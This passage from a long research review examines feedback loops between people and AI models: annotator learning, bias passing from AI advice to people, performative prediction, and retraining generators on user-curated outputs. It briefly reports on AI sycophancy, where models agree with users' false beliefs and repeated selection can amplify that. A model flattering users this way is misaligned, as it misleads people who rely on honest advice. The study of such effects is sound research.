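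The reply is weakest for personal advice, where there is often no right answer to check against and only the user knows the circumstances. Developers can still test for sycophancy without relying on users' approval, as OpenAI promised to do. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, want regulators to require such tests before release and independent monitoring afterwards. One way to build a test is to use cases that other people have already judged, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit posts. The resulting standard is the opinion of a particular community, but the model's answer to the user can't change it.

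Developers could also ask people to rate advice a month later, when they know how things turned out. That would help with advice that backfires visibly, such as encouragement to send an angry resignation letter. It would help less with advice after which the user never tried to mend a quarrel, because a user who still believes they were right may see the lost friendship as proof that the advice was good.

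## Lasting changes in the people who train and use models

Schroeder and colleagues' labellers could see the suggested labels while working, and Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions after a single session, so neither study shows what effects remain after people stop using the model. A person might keep a skill, which makes them better at a task by a standard that doesn't depend on the model. They might also keep a habit after the reason for it has disappeared, or a bias, a systematic error in their own judgement. All of these are changes in $h_t$, the person's state, but a skill improves the labels the person gives next, while a bias makes them worse.

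### Skills learned with the Wekinator

Some of the clearest examples of users gaining skill come from the Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into sound. A user demonstrates a few gestures, pairs each with the label or sound it should produce, trains the model within seconds, and tests it by moving. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied seven composers over ten weekly meetings, 21 students doing a course assignment, and a professional cellist with sensors in her bow. The program gave no hints about machine learning, so users had to work out from the model's responses which examples helped.

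Ten of the students reported that they had learned to give clearer examples. One wrote that, with a motion sensor, it was crucial to tilt the device all the way instead of halfway. Some worked out, without being taught it in class, that they should record about the same number of examples of each kind. Twelve students changed their minds about which gestures to use, because their first attempts had failed or because the model did something unexpectedly useful with a new gesture. This change is less clearly a skill, because a student who swaps a difficult gesture for an easy one may have learned what such models can do, or may only have lowered their ambitions.

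A cellist built eight models that recognised aspects of her bowing. One of them kept confusing two bouncing strokes, spiccato and ricochet. She re-examined her technique and found that her spiccato was too much like ricochet. After she corrected it, she could train a better model, and the cello sounded better too. This is a strong example because the cello's better sound is an improvement even if no one uses the model again.

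The cellist could not have relied for this on the usual accuracy score, cross-validation, which trains a model on some of the examples and tests it on the rest. Fiebrink and colleagues compared this score with the cellist's ratings on six tasks, and on four of them the models she rated higher tended to score lower. In one early dataset, every example of one class had the wrong label. The model learned the wrong labels easily and scored well, but it was useless. The cellist found such problems by playing to the model and watching what it did.

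All this evidence comes from people who were still using the program. Nobody tested the students' examples on a different system or checked the cellist's spiccato a month later. No comparison group practised the same gestures without a model.

### What people learn from labelling alone

A comparison group matters because people's labels can change without a model, as they did for the experts who sorted web pages twice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people who labelled dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were experts (five psychologists and five communication specialists), and the others were five teachers, five parents and five adolescents. A model had written the dialogues but proposed no labels. The annotators marked which of 20 techniques they saw, such as flattery, and described the intentions, reactions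 and possible consequences in their own words. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

| Measure | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per dialogue | 6.56 minutes | 5.86 minutes |
| Certainty about answers, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 |
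| Consequences listed per dialogue, non-experts | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Agreement on techniques (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Workload score | 50.8 | 60.6 |

People became faster and more confident, and the experts noticed more, but the small rise in agreement was not statistically significant. On average, people kept only 65% of their original technique labels. They rated their competence higher on one questionnaire and their task performance lower on another. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that learners become more aware of their own mistakes. The participants may also have been tired after four weeks of this work.

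The task has no agreed right answers, so the researchers used language models as a further test of quality. They gave a model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measured how closely its labels for the main set matched the annotators' labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.521 with examples from the first round and 0.536 with examples from the second. This small gain may not reflect greater accuracy. Between the two rounds, a meeting cleared up questions about the task, and the same 25 people labelled the main set after that meeting. The second-round labels may therefore have matched the main set better because the annotators had the same clarifications in mind for both.

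The study had no comparison group that waited a month between rounds without labelling anything, so it can't show how much of the change came from practice. Suggested labels can't have caused the change, because there were none. A difference between someone's first and last labels is therefore weak evidence that the model they were training influenced them. The same caution applies when people change their criteria during grading. The cellist's case is more convincing because the model confused two particular strokes and she then found a fault in one of them.

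### Habits formed while training an AI

People may also behave differently simply because they believe a model is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, here $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

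In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam on the screen reminded them of this. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but did not reject more of the higher offers. Their rejections cost them a little money. The bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 put 15 cents at risk.

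Participants might have been hoping for better offers from the AI later. But in a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only other participants would meet the AI. According to *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an account from Washington University in St. Louis, the result was much the same when nobody in the study would meet the AI.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments and tested whether the change they saw in participants' behaviour lasted. They invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time. People who had trained one earlier still showed the changed behaviour, and the researchers concluded that it had become habitual.

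The evidence that the behaviour persisted is stronger than the evidence that it was a habit. Someone who rejected $2 out of $10 in the first session might have done so again to be consistent, or because they had decided while playing that the offer was unacceptable. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In the same article, Kool said that people might not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

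*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), a follow-up, tested how much people calculated when training an AI that would learn to respond to offers instead of making them. A participant who wanted as much money as possible should have accepted low offers, both to earn money now and to train an AI that would accept low offers from them later. People rejected unfair offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a sign of intuition. The result is good evidence against selfish calculation, but it doesn't rule out deliberation, since a person can decide after careful thought to give up money for a fairer AI.

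Believing that their choices will train a model is enough to change what people choose, even if the model produces no output. This makes it hard for a developer to learn the ordinary preferences of people who know they are training a model. Asking the same people again after telling them the training is over may not solve the problem.

### How a network amplified a small bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on bias that passes from people to a model and back. In the first experiment, 50 people saw each set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. People answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a small but statistically significant bias.

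Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad. The network answered "more sad" for 65.33% of the sets. A network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so something in the human labels caused the amplification.

The researchers suspected noise in people's answers, which were right only 63% of the time. When labels are unreliable, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. To test this, they made two artificial sets of labels with the same three-point bias, one otherwise accurate and the other otherwise random.

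| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

Bias here means the percentage of "more sad" answers above 50%. The network trained on random labels answered "more sad" every time.

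The reason is that a classifier normally gives whichever answer it considers more probable. For a set of faces $x$, it answers "more sad" whenever

$$P(\text{labelled ``more sad''} \mid x) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the labels are random and 53% are "more sad", this probability is 0.53 for every set, so the network always gives the same answer. With nearly accurate labels, the probability is close to 0 or 1 for most sets, and a small bias rarely moves it across one half. Human labels fall between these extremes. Suppose, for example, that there are four equally common kinds of set:

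| Faces | People who answer "more sad" | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 74% | More sad |
| Slightly sad | 58% | More sad |
| Slightly happy | 51% | More sad |
| Clearly happy | 29% | More happy |

People in this example answer "more sad" 53% of the time and are right 63% of the time, as in the experiment. The network answers "more sad" 75% of the time because it always gives that answer for slightly happy faces, even though the percentage for those faces is only 51%. If it answered at random in proportion to these percentages, it would answer "more sad" 53% of the time overall, but it would also make more mistakes, so developers rarely want this.

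### How people changed when they worked with the network

Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets without help and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in people's first answer to each set of faces. People gave it before seeing the network's answer to that set, so anchoring on that answer can't affect this measure. The share of "more sad" first answers rose to 56.3% overall, and it increased from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People had apparently learned the network's bias from its earlier answers.

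In the human-only version, another 50 people took the network's place. They looked at the first group's answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new sets, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. A further 50 people then worked with these answers, and their own bias did not change significantly.

Two more groups were misled about their partner. One worked with the network but believed it was a person, and the other worked with human answers but believed they came from an AI.

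| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

The description of the source had a large effect on whether people changed an answer, much larger than the effect of the real source. Both contributed to the growth of bias over time. So the network influenced people partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people believed the answers came from an AI.

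These comparisons don't show that a network spreads bias more than an equally biased person would, because the human answers were less biased than the network's. The human answers also came from 50 people, six from each, although participants believed they had a single partner. One person who consistently leaned towards "more sad" might have influenced them more than this mixture did.

### Accurate advice and advice that opposes a stereotype

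The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved right. They worked in turn with three simple programs: one always correct, one about 25 points too high on average, and one with random errors. Again, people gave their own estimate before seeing the program's.

After working with the accurate program, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. After working with the biased program, the rightward bias in their estimates grew by about two points. The two changes were equally large on a common scale, but people believed the accurate program had influenced them more. Someone learning from a model may therefore be unable to tell whether they are gaining a skill or a bias. They would need feedback from another source, as the cellist had from the sound of her instrument.

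A model can also push people against a bias they already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 participants. Participants saw photographs of strangers and chose character traits to match their first impressions. Without advice, they tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. They then repeated the task with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that followed the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and those that went against them reversed it. Both effects also appeared when GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of the people in the photographs.

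Allan and colleagues found that advice opposing the stereotypes carried over into people's choices less than advice that followed them. In their second experiment, participants' choices contained 46% of the bias in the stereotypical recommendations, but only 29% of the bias in the counter-stereotypical ones. Part of this gap is expected because the figures include the bias people started with. If both kinds of advice shifted choices by 37.5% of the advice's own bias, and people began with a stereotypical bias equal to 8.5% of it, the results would be $37.5 + 8.5 = 46\%$ and $37.5 - 8.5 = 29\%$. Acceptance rates provide separate evidence of resistance. People accepted stereotypically female traits for men less often than stereotypically male ones, but for women it made no difference which kind the advice recommended.

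The researchers took these measurements while the advice was on the screen, so the reversal may have ended when the advice did.

### Errors that continue without the model

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested what happens after an AI stops advising people. Participants classified images of tissue for signs of an invented disease. Each image contained dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the others had the opposite rule. A supposed AI gave the correct answer for 50 of the 60 images, but it was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. People who worked without the AI seldom made mistakes on these images.

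In the second experiment, people got 35% of the 40/60 images wrong when they had the AI's advice, compared with 6% for people who had no advice. Both groups then classified more images unaided. The error rate in the group that had used the AI fell to 18%, still well above the other group's 5%. In the third experiment, the error rate on these images was about the same after the AI was switched off (33%) as it had been with the AI on (37%). Doing the task unaided first didn't protect people either, as their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI began to advise them.

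Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking carefully while they had advice and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Images with equal numbers of dark and light cells help to separate these explanations, because the AI had never advised anyone on such images and looking more carefully would not reveal a majority. Yet in both experiments, people who had started with the AI put these images in the category it had wrongly chosen for the 40/60 images more often than the comparison group did.

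This fits the second explanation better. All of the AI's recommendations were consistent with a simple rule of calling a sample positive if more than about 35% of its cells were dark. Someone who had learned that rule would get the 40/60 images wrong, call the 50/50 images positive, and get everything else right. Carelessness would not explain why people leaned toward calling the 50/50 images positive.

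Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected some. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, later tested whether a warning would help. In one experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes roughly halved errors on the critical images after the AI was switched off, from about 28% to 14%. But in another, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help. In the first two of the paper's three experiments, warnings had no significant effect on how people classified the 50/50 images.

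In 2023 the researchers described the inherited bias as a long-term influence, but their evidence covers a single session. The later version of the task took about 14 minutes, and participants received no feedback that might have corrected their unaided answers. A doctor who later learns which patients were ill would be more likely to notice the error.

### Whether the loop closes

A bias can grow from round to round only if people who have learned it from a model label new data and a new model learns from those labels. Glickman and Sharot trained their network once, on the first group's answers, and did not retrain it on answers from the people it had influenced. They showed that a network can amplify a human bias and that people can learn the amplified bias, and they inferred a loop from these two results. They also say that how long the bias lasts in people still needs to be tested.

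The results don't show whether a second network would have been more biased than the first. The noise test suggests that amplification depends on how consistent the labels are. If people had copied the first network exactly, the second would have learned from very consistent labels and probably stayed near 65%. If they had become more biased but remained as inconsistent as before, it might have exceeded 65%. What people do between rounds also matters. The first group's bias shrank as they practised without a model, from 56.7% "more sad" answers in their first block of trials to 51.9% in the later ones.

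## Where repeated mutual adjustment settles

Glickman and Sharot's results do not show where a loop between people and models would end up after many rounds. Researchers who study such loops look for a fixed point, a state in which further rounds of adjustment change neither the person nor the model. They then work out whether the loop reaches that state and how good it is.

### A person and a model that move toward each other

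An invented example with two equations illustrates the main possibilities. Suppose a person accepts a share $h$ of borderline items, such as job applications that only just meet the requirements, and a model accepts a share $m$. In each round, both adjust to the other's previous share:

$$h_{t+1} = (1-a)h_0 + a\,m_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = (1-b)m_0 + b\,h_t$$

The starting tendencies $h_0$ and $m_0$ are the shares that the person and the model would accept if left alone. The number $a$ is how far the person moves from their own tendency toward the model's share, and $b$ is how far retraining moves the model toward the person's. A value of 0 means that side ignores the other, and 1 means it copies the other completely. Nobody has fitted these equations to data.

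Let the person start at $h_0 = 0.40$ and the model at $m_0 = 0.80$, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$.

| Round | Person accepts | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.456 | 0.576 |
| Fixed point | 0.467 | 0.533 |

They overshoot at first because each responds to where the other was a round ago. In round 3 they almost agree, but they move apart again in round 4, so a developer who stopped at round 3 would mistake a passing coincidence for a settled result. To find the fixed point, set each share equal to its next value. That gives $h = 0.2 + 0.5m$ and $m = 0.16 + 0.8h$, and in general

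$$h^* = \frac{(1-a)h_0 + a(1-b)m_0}{1-ab}, \qquad m^* = \frac{(1-b)m_0 + b(1-a)h_0}{1-ab}$$

Every two rounds, the distance to the fixed point is multiplied by $ab$, which is 0.4 here. The loop therefore settles whenever $ab$ is below 1.

If $a = b = 1$, the equations become $h = m$ and $m = h$, so any value works as long as the person and the model share it. If the person started at 0.40 and the model at 0.80, and both updated at the same time, each would copy the other's last share and they would swap values forever. If they took turns instead, both would end at 0.80 if the person moved first and at 0.40 if the model did.

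When a person and a model have adjusted to each other, their agreement is no evidence that either is right. The equations don't include the correct share, so the gap between the two falls from 0.40 to 0.07 whatever that share is. If it is 0.50, both have improved by the time they settle, but if it is 0.80, the model was right at the start and retraining made it wrong.

### Performative prediction

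Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of models that change their own data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. The theory writes $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once model $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, or error, on example $z$. It distinguishes a stable model from the best one:

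$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The best model has the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce.

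Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability $0.5 + \theta$, and the true probability is then $0.7 + 0.2\theta$.

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The best model exaggerates its forecast because a bolder forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The same could happen with suggested labels. If people partly follow the suggestions, bolder ones make people's labels easier to predict, which can lower the model's measured error without making the labels more correct.

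Ordinary retraining leads to the stable model, not the best one. Each new model fits the data that the last one produced, so each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $0.2 + 0.2\theta$. Starting from 0, $\theta$ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The loss must curve upward by at least $\gamma$, which makes one model clearly the best fit to any given data. $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so when this is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. When the data respond weakly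 to the model and the loss is strongly curved, the stable and best models are also close together.

Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, much as a warning of heavy traffic might keep drivers off a road. Each retraining fits the last outcome, so the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

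### People who remember earlier models

In this theory, a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. People with memories don't fit that assumption. Vicente and Matute's participants, for example, classified images differently after working with a biased AI, even once it was switched off. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data $d_t$ depend on the previous data as well as on the current model:

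$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the rule by which the population responds. The fixed point now consists of a population that has stopped changing under the model and a model that best fits that population.

Convergence needs a stricter condition, $\varepsilon(1 + \beta/\gamma) < 1$, where $\varepsilon$ now limits the effect of the previous data as well as that of the model. In one example, people's next value is $1 + \varepsilon x + \varepsilon p$, where $x$ is their last value and $p$ is the model's prediction. Retraining sets $p = x$, so the next value is $1 + 2\varepsilon x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a value of 1 grows to 1.8, then 2.44, and settles at 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, it grows without limit. It would settle at 2.5 if people responded only to the prediction, so memory can prevent retraining from converging.

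Brown and colleagues also considered waiting for people to get used to a model before retraining it. In a simulation of loan applicants who learned about changes at three different speeds, waiting could reduce the number of retrainings but took more time overall. In a labelling project, waiting would mean leaving a model in place until labellers' answers stopped changing.

There is no clear way to check in practice whether people follow a fixed response rule, let alone how sensitive that rule is to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses a more general case, in which the data may depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. For example, a listener's taste may depend on years of recommendations from a music service.

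### Labels made with the model's help

Performative prediction evaluates a model on data that the model influenced. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) adds a correct answer that the model cannot influence, such as the illness a patient actually has. In the paper's example, a company trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses, gives the model to the doctors, and trains the next version on the diagnoses they make with its help.

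Let $u_t$ be the quality of the model in round $t$, measured against the correct answers, and let $\Delta(u)$ be the average quality of people's answers when they work with a model of quality $u$. If each new model copies those answers perfectly, then

$$u_{t+1} = \Delta(u_t)$$

The next version of the model is better if people improve on the current one and worse if they do worse than it. The process is stable where $\Delta(u) = u$, meaning that the model performs as well as the people it learns from. There may be several such points, some of them poor, so a company that compares its model only with human labels can't tell a good stable point from a bad one.

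To estimate part of this curve, Sühr and colleagues asked people to choose which of 18 items to pack in a knapsack to maximise the total value without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, which gives an exact standard for judging their choices. Some of the 1,408 participants worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models.

| Suggestions | Model's share of the best possible value | People's share |
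|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Worst model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Best model | 92% | 92.6% |

People did much better than the worst model but hardly better than the best one. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a company could start with a poor model and settle at around 92% after several rounds. Bonuses didn't improve the performance of people who worked without suggestions.

The stable point of 92% is uncertain. At that level, people's improvement on the model became too small to distinguish from zero, but the study tested no better model, so the real stable point could be higher. The 92% value is also only slightly above what people achieved alone. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the loop, since they trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of people's answers. If a new model copied people imperfectly, the loop could settle lower.

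People sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the model's suggestion, even though both values were on the screen. Automatically keeping the better of the two would be an easy way to raise the stable point, but it works only for tasks where a program can score the answers.

### Changing the machine's learning rule

The knapsack study inferred where a loop would settle. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, let people and a machine adapt to each other repeatedly. Participants moved a cursor to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, $h$, and on a number, $m$, that the machine chose and did not display. The machine had a cost of its own to reduce. The two costs were

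$$c_H = \tfrac12 h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac13 hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

All three experiments, each with 20 people, used these same costs and differed only in how the machine adapted. Game theory predicts a different settling point for each.

| How the machine adapts | Predicted $h$ and $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
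|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly or not at all | −0.20, −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Almost instantly, to its best reply | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| By estimating how the person responds to it | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| By testing changes to its own response rule | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The second is a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the person, who can take the machine's quick replies into account.

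In the first experiment, people moved from the first point to the second as the machine adapted faster. The slowest setting is a weak test because the machine held $m$ at −0.20, so people only had to find the best reply to a constant. In the second experiment, people and machine moved toward the third point, but the change was statistically clear only in how they responded to each other, not in the positions they chose.

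In the third experiment, the machine set $m$ to a multiple of $h$, tried a slightly different multiple, and moved toward whichever lowered its own cost. After ten rounds, its cost was not significantly different from the minimum. If $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$, the terms $\tfrac{2}{15}h$ and $-\tfrac{22}{75}m$ cancel, and the person's cost is lowest at $h = 0$. This makes $m = 0$ as well, which is the machine's ideal point. People were still making the bar as short as they could, but the machine's rule determined which value of $h$ made it shortest.

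A different rule can favour the person. Isa (2025), in *An Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, describes a machine that doesn't know the cost it should reduce and estimates the best point from people's responses. The algorithm is designed to settle where the person's cost is lowest. Isa tested it with 80 people.

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of learning algorithm can affect where a person and a machine settle, even when neither changes its goal. They are less informative about labelling, because the bar gave participants a fixed goal and immediate feedback, whereas a labeller's idea of the category may change and nothing on the screen shows by how much.

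### Retraining on the outputs people choose

Image generators often display four versions of a picture and let the user pick one to enlarge. At least one public dataset consists of pictures that users picked in this way, and developers can train later models on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this continues. Suppose people choose with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is how much they like output $x$. If they choose from a very large set and the next model learns only from their choices, then

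$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the model produces $x$ after $t$ rounds. Repeating this $t$ times multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescales them, which is Shapira and colleagues' formula for RLHF with $\beta = t$. Each round of selection therefore works like a stronger dose of RLHF, although nobody has built a reward model. In the earlier example of a model that agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, five rounds of selection would raise agreement to 97%. In the long run, the model produces only the outputs that people like most.

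Ferbach and colleagues confirmed this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a program standing in for the people. When the program preferred aeroplanes, they came to dominate the generator's output. The classes also became unequal when the program preferred the pictures a classifier was most confident about, although that rule didn't specify a class. Mixing in real pictures kept the classes roughly equal while still raising the average score.

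### When preferences change too

In that analysis, people's preferences never change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them move toward whatever the model produces. If $w_t$ describes which features people like in round $t$ and $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$ is the average of those features in the new model's outputs, then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,w_t + \rho\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

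with $\rho$ setting how quickly people adapt. In the two-equation example, $h_0$ pulled the person back toward their own tendency in every round. Here nothing does, because each change starts from the last preference. If the model also learns only from people's choices, any single output can become a fixed point, and one with a large enough head start in both the model and people's preferences eventually drives out the rest.

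Training partly on a fixed set of reference data, such as real pictures, gives the model something like $m_0$. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data there is only one fixed point, which the loop reaches from any start. This fixed point depends on which reference data the developer chooses, so it isn't neutral.

One test of the theory used CIFAR-10 and simulated users. With no reference data, users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who preferred cats led the model toward cats. When 90% of the training pictures were real, the classes stayed close to equal for both initial preferences.

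Neither result is a strong test of changing preferences. In the main runs, $\rho$ was 0.01, so after 20 rounds the original preference still had a weight of $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. Users with completely fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same takeovers. Runs that start with the same preferences but different models would test more directly whether a head start decides the outcome. The near-equal classes are also to be expected, because nine-tenths of every training set is balanced by design.

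The proof doesn't cover the experiment either. At the experiment's setting for how sharply users choose, the proof guarantees a single fixed point only if the model produces fewer than about one in ten billion training pictures. Wei and colleagues note that their limits are worst cases and that larger shares of model-produced pictures can work in practice. For now, the evidence that a realistic amount of reference data is enough comes from simulations.

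In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025) study a model whose owner filters the outputs before the public chooses among them. They prove that no repeated selection of this kind, using the usual formula for pairwise preferences, can simultaneously preserve diversity, give the owner and the public equal influence, and make the result independent of the starting point.

Disagreement among the people choosing can help preserve variety. If half the choices always come from people who like long texts and half from people who like short ones, both kinds of text stay in the training data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) develops this idea and tests it with conflicting preferences about text length. But some people may choose in bad faith. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of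 real data did not protect the model when an attacker manipulated some of the choices.

### Assumptions that real labelling breaks

The convergence proofs for performative prediction assume that a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Labellers can respond more abruptly. When two EvalGen participants decided that only "most" entities, rather than "all", had to be proper nouns, a whole class of outputs went from bad to good at once. If a slight change in a model can trigger such a decision, the labels can jump, as in the example where the forecast alternated between 0 and 1.

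The proofs also require the loss to curve upward everywhere as a function of the model's parameters, which is generally not true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of a network's predictions. That suits labelling better, since people respond to a model's predictions and never see its parameters.

The number of labels is also limited. Perdomo and colleagues show that with enough examples in each round, retraining gets close to the stable model and stays there. But the number that guarantees this grows very quickly with the number of values in each example, including its label. With five features and a label, getting ten times closer could take a million times as many examples. This is a worst case, but when one person labels only a few hundred items, the model will probably keep shifting even after their judgement has settled.

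In large projects, raters may leave between rounds, developers may replace the model with one of a different design, and new kinds of input may arrive. Each change alters the equations, so the fixed point moves before the process reaches it. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that annotators sometimes pass their work to other AI models, so the labels may not come from humans. A developer might then think that a model is adjusting to people when it is partly adjusting to another model.

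Many projects also stop long before a fixed point would matter. In the two-equation example with $a = b = 0.9$, four rounds would close only about a third of the distance to the fixed point. The result would depend heavily on where the person and the model began, and on whether the developer stopped after an odd or even number of rounds.

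## Experiments and records that separate human from model influence

To apply equations like these to a real project, a developer would need to know how much people change in response to the model and how much the model changes in response to them. Observing them together rarely reveals this, because both change at once. Researchers have five main ways to separate the two effects, each of which holds something fixed.

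| Method | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The model, or the person's way of responding | The other side, as it learns |
| Replacing | The items and the learning algorithm | Whether a person or a program supplies the labels |
| Swapping | The labelled data | Which model learns from them |
| Withholding | The labellers and the model | Whether labellers see the model's suggestion |
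| Tracing | All the training examples except one | Whether that example is included |

### Freezing one side

Some of the clearest freezing experiments involve brain-computer interfaces, in which a program called a decoder turns brain activity into an output such as cursor movement. Users learn to produce activity that the decoder can read, while many decoders retrain on the user's activity, so an improvement could come from either. In interfaces that produce speech, it could also come from the language model that helps guess the words. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of these systems, recommends reporting gains from the user and the model separately.

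Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, froze the decoder for up to 19 days while two macaques learned to move a cursor to targets. They recorded from the same neurons every day, 15 in one monkey and 10 in the other. Both monkeys became faster and more accurate, and since the decoder never changed, the improvement came from the monkeys. In a harder test, Ganguly and Carmena scrambled a decoder so that it no longer predicted arm movements. Within a few days, one monkey completed 94% of trials correctly with it.

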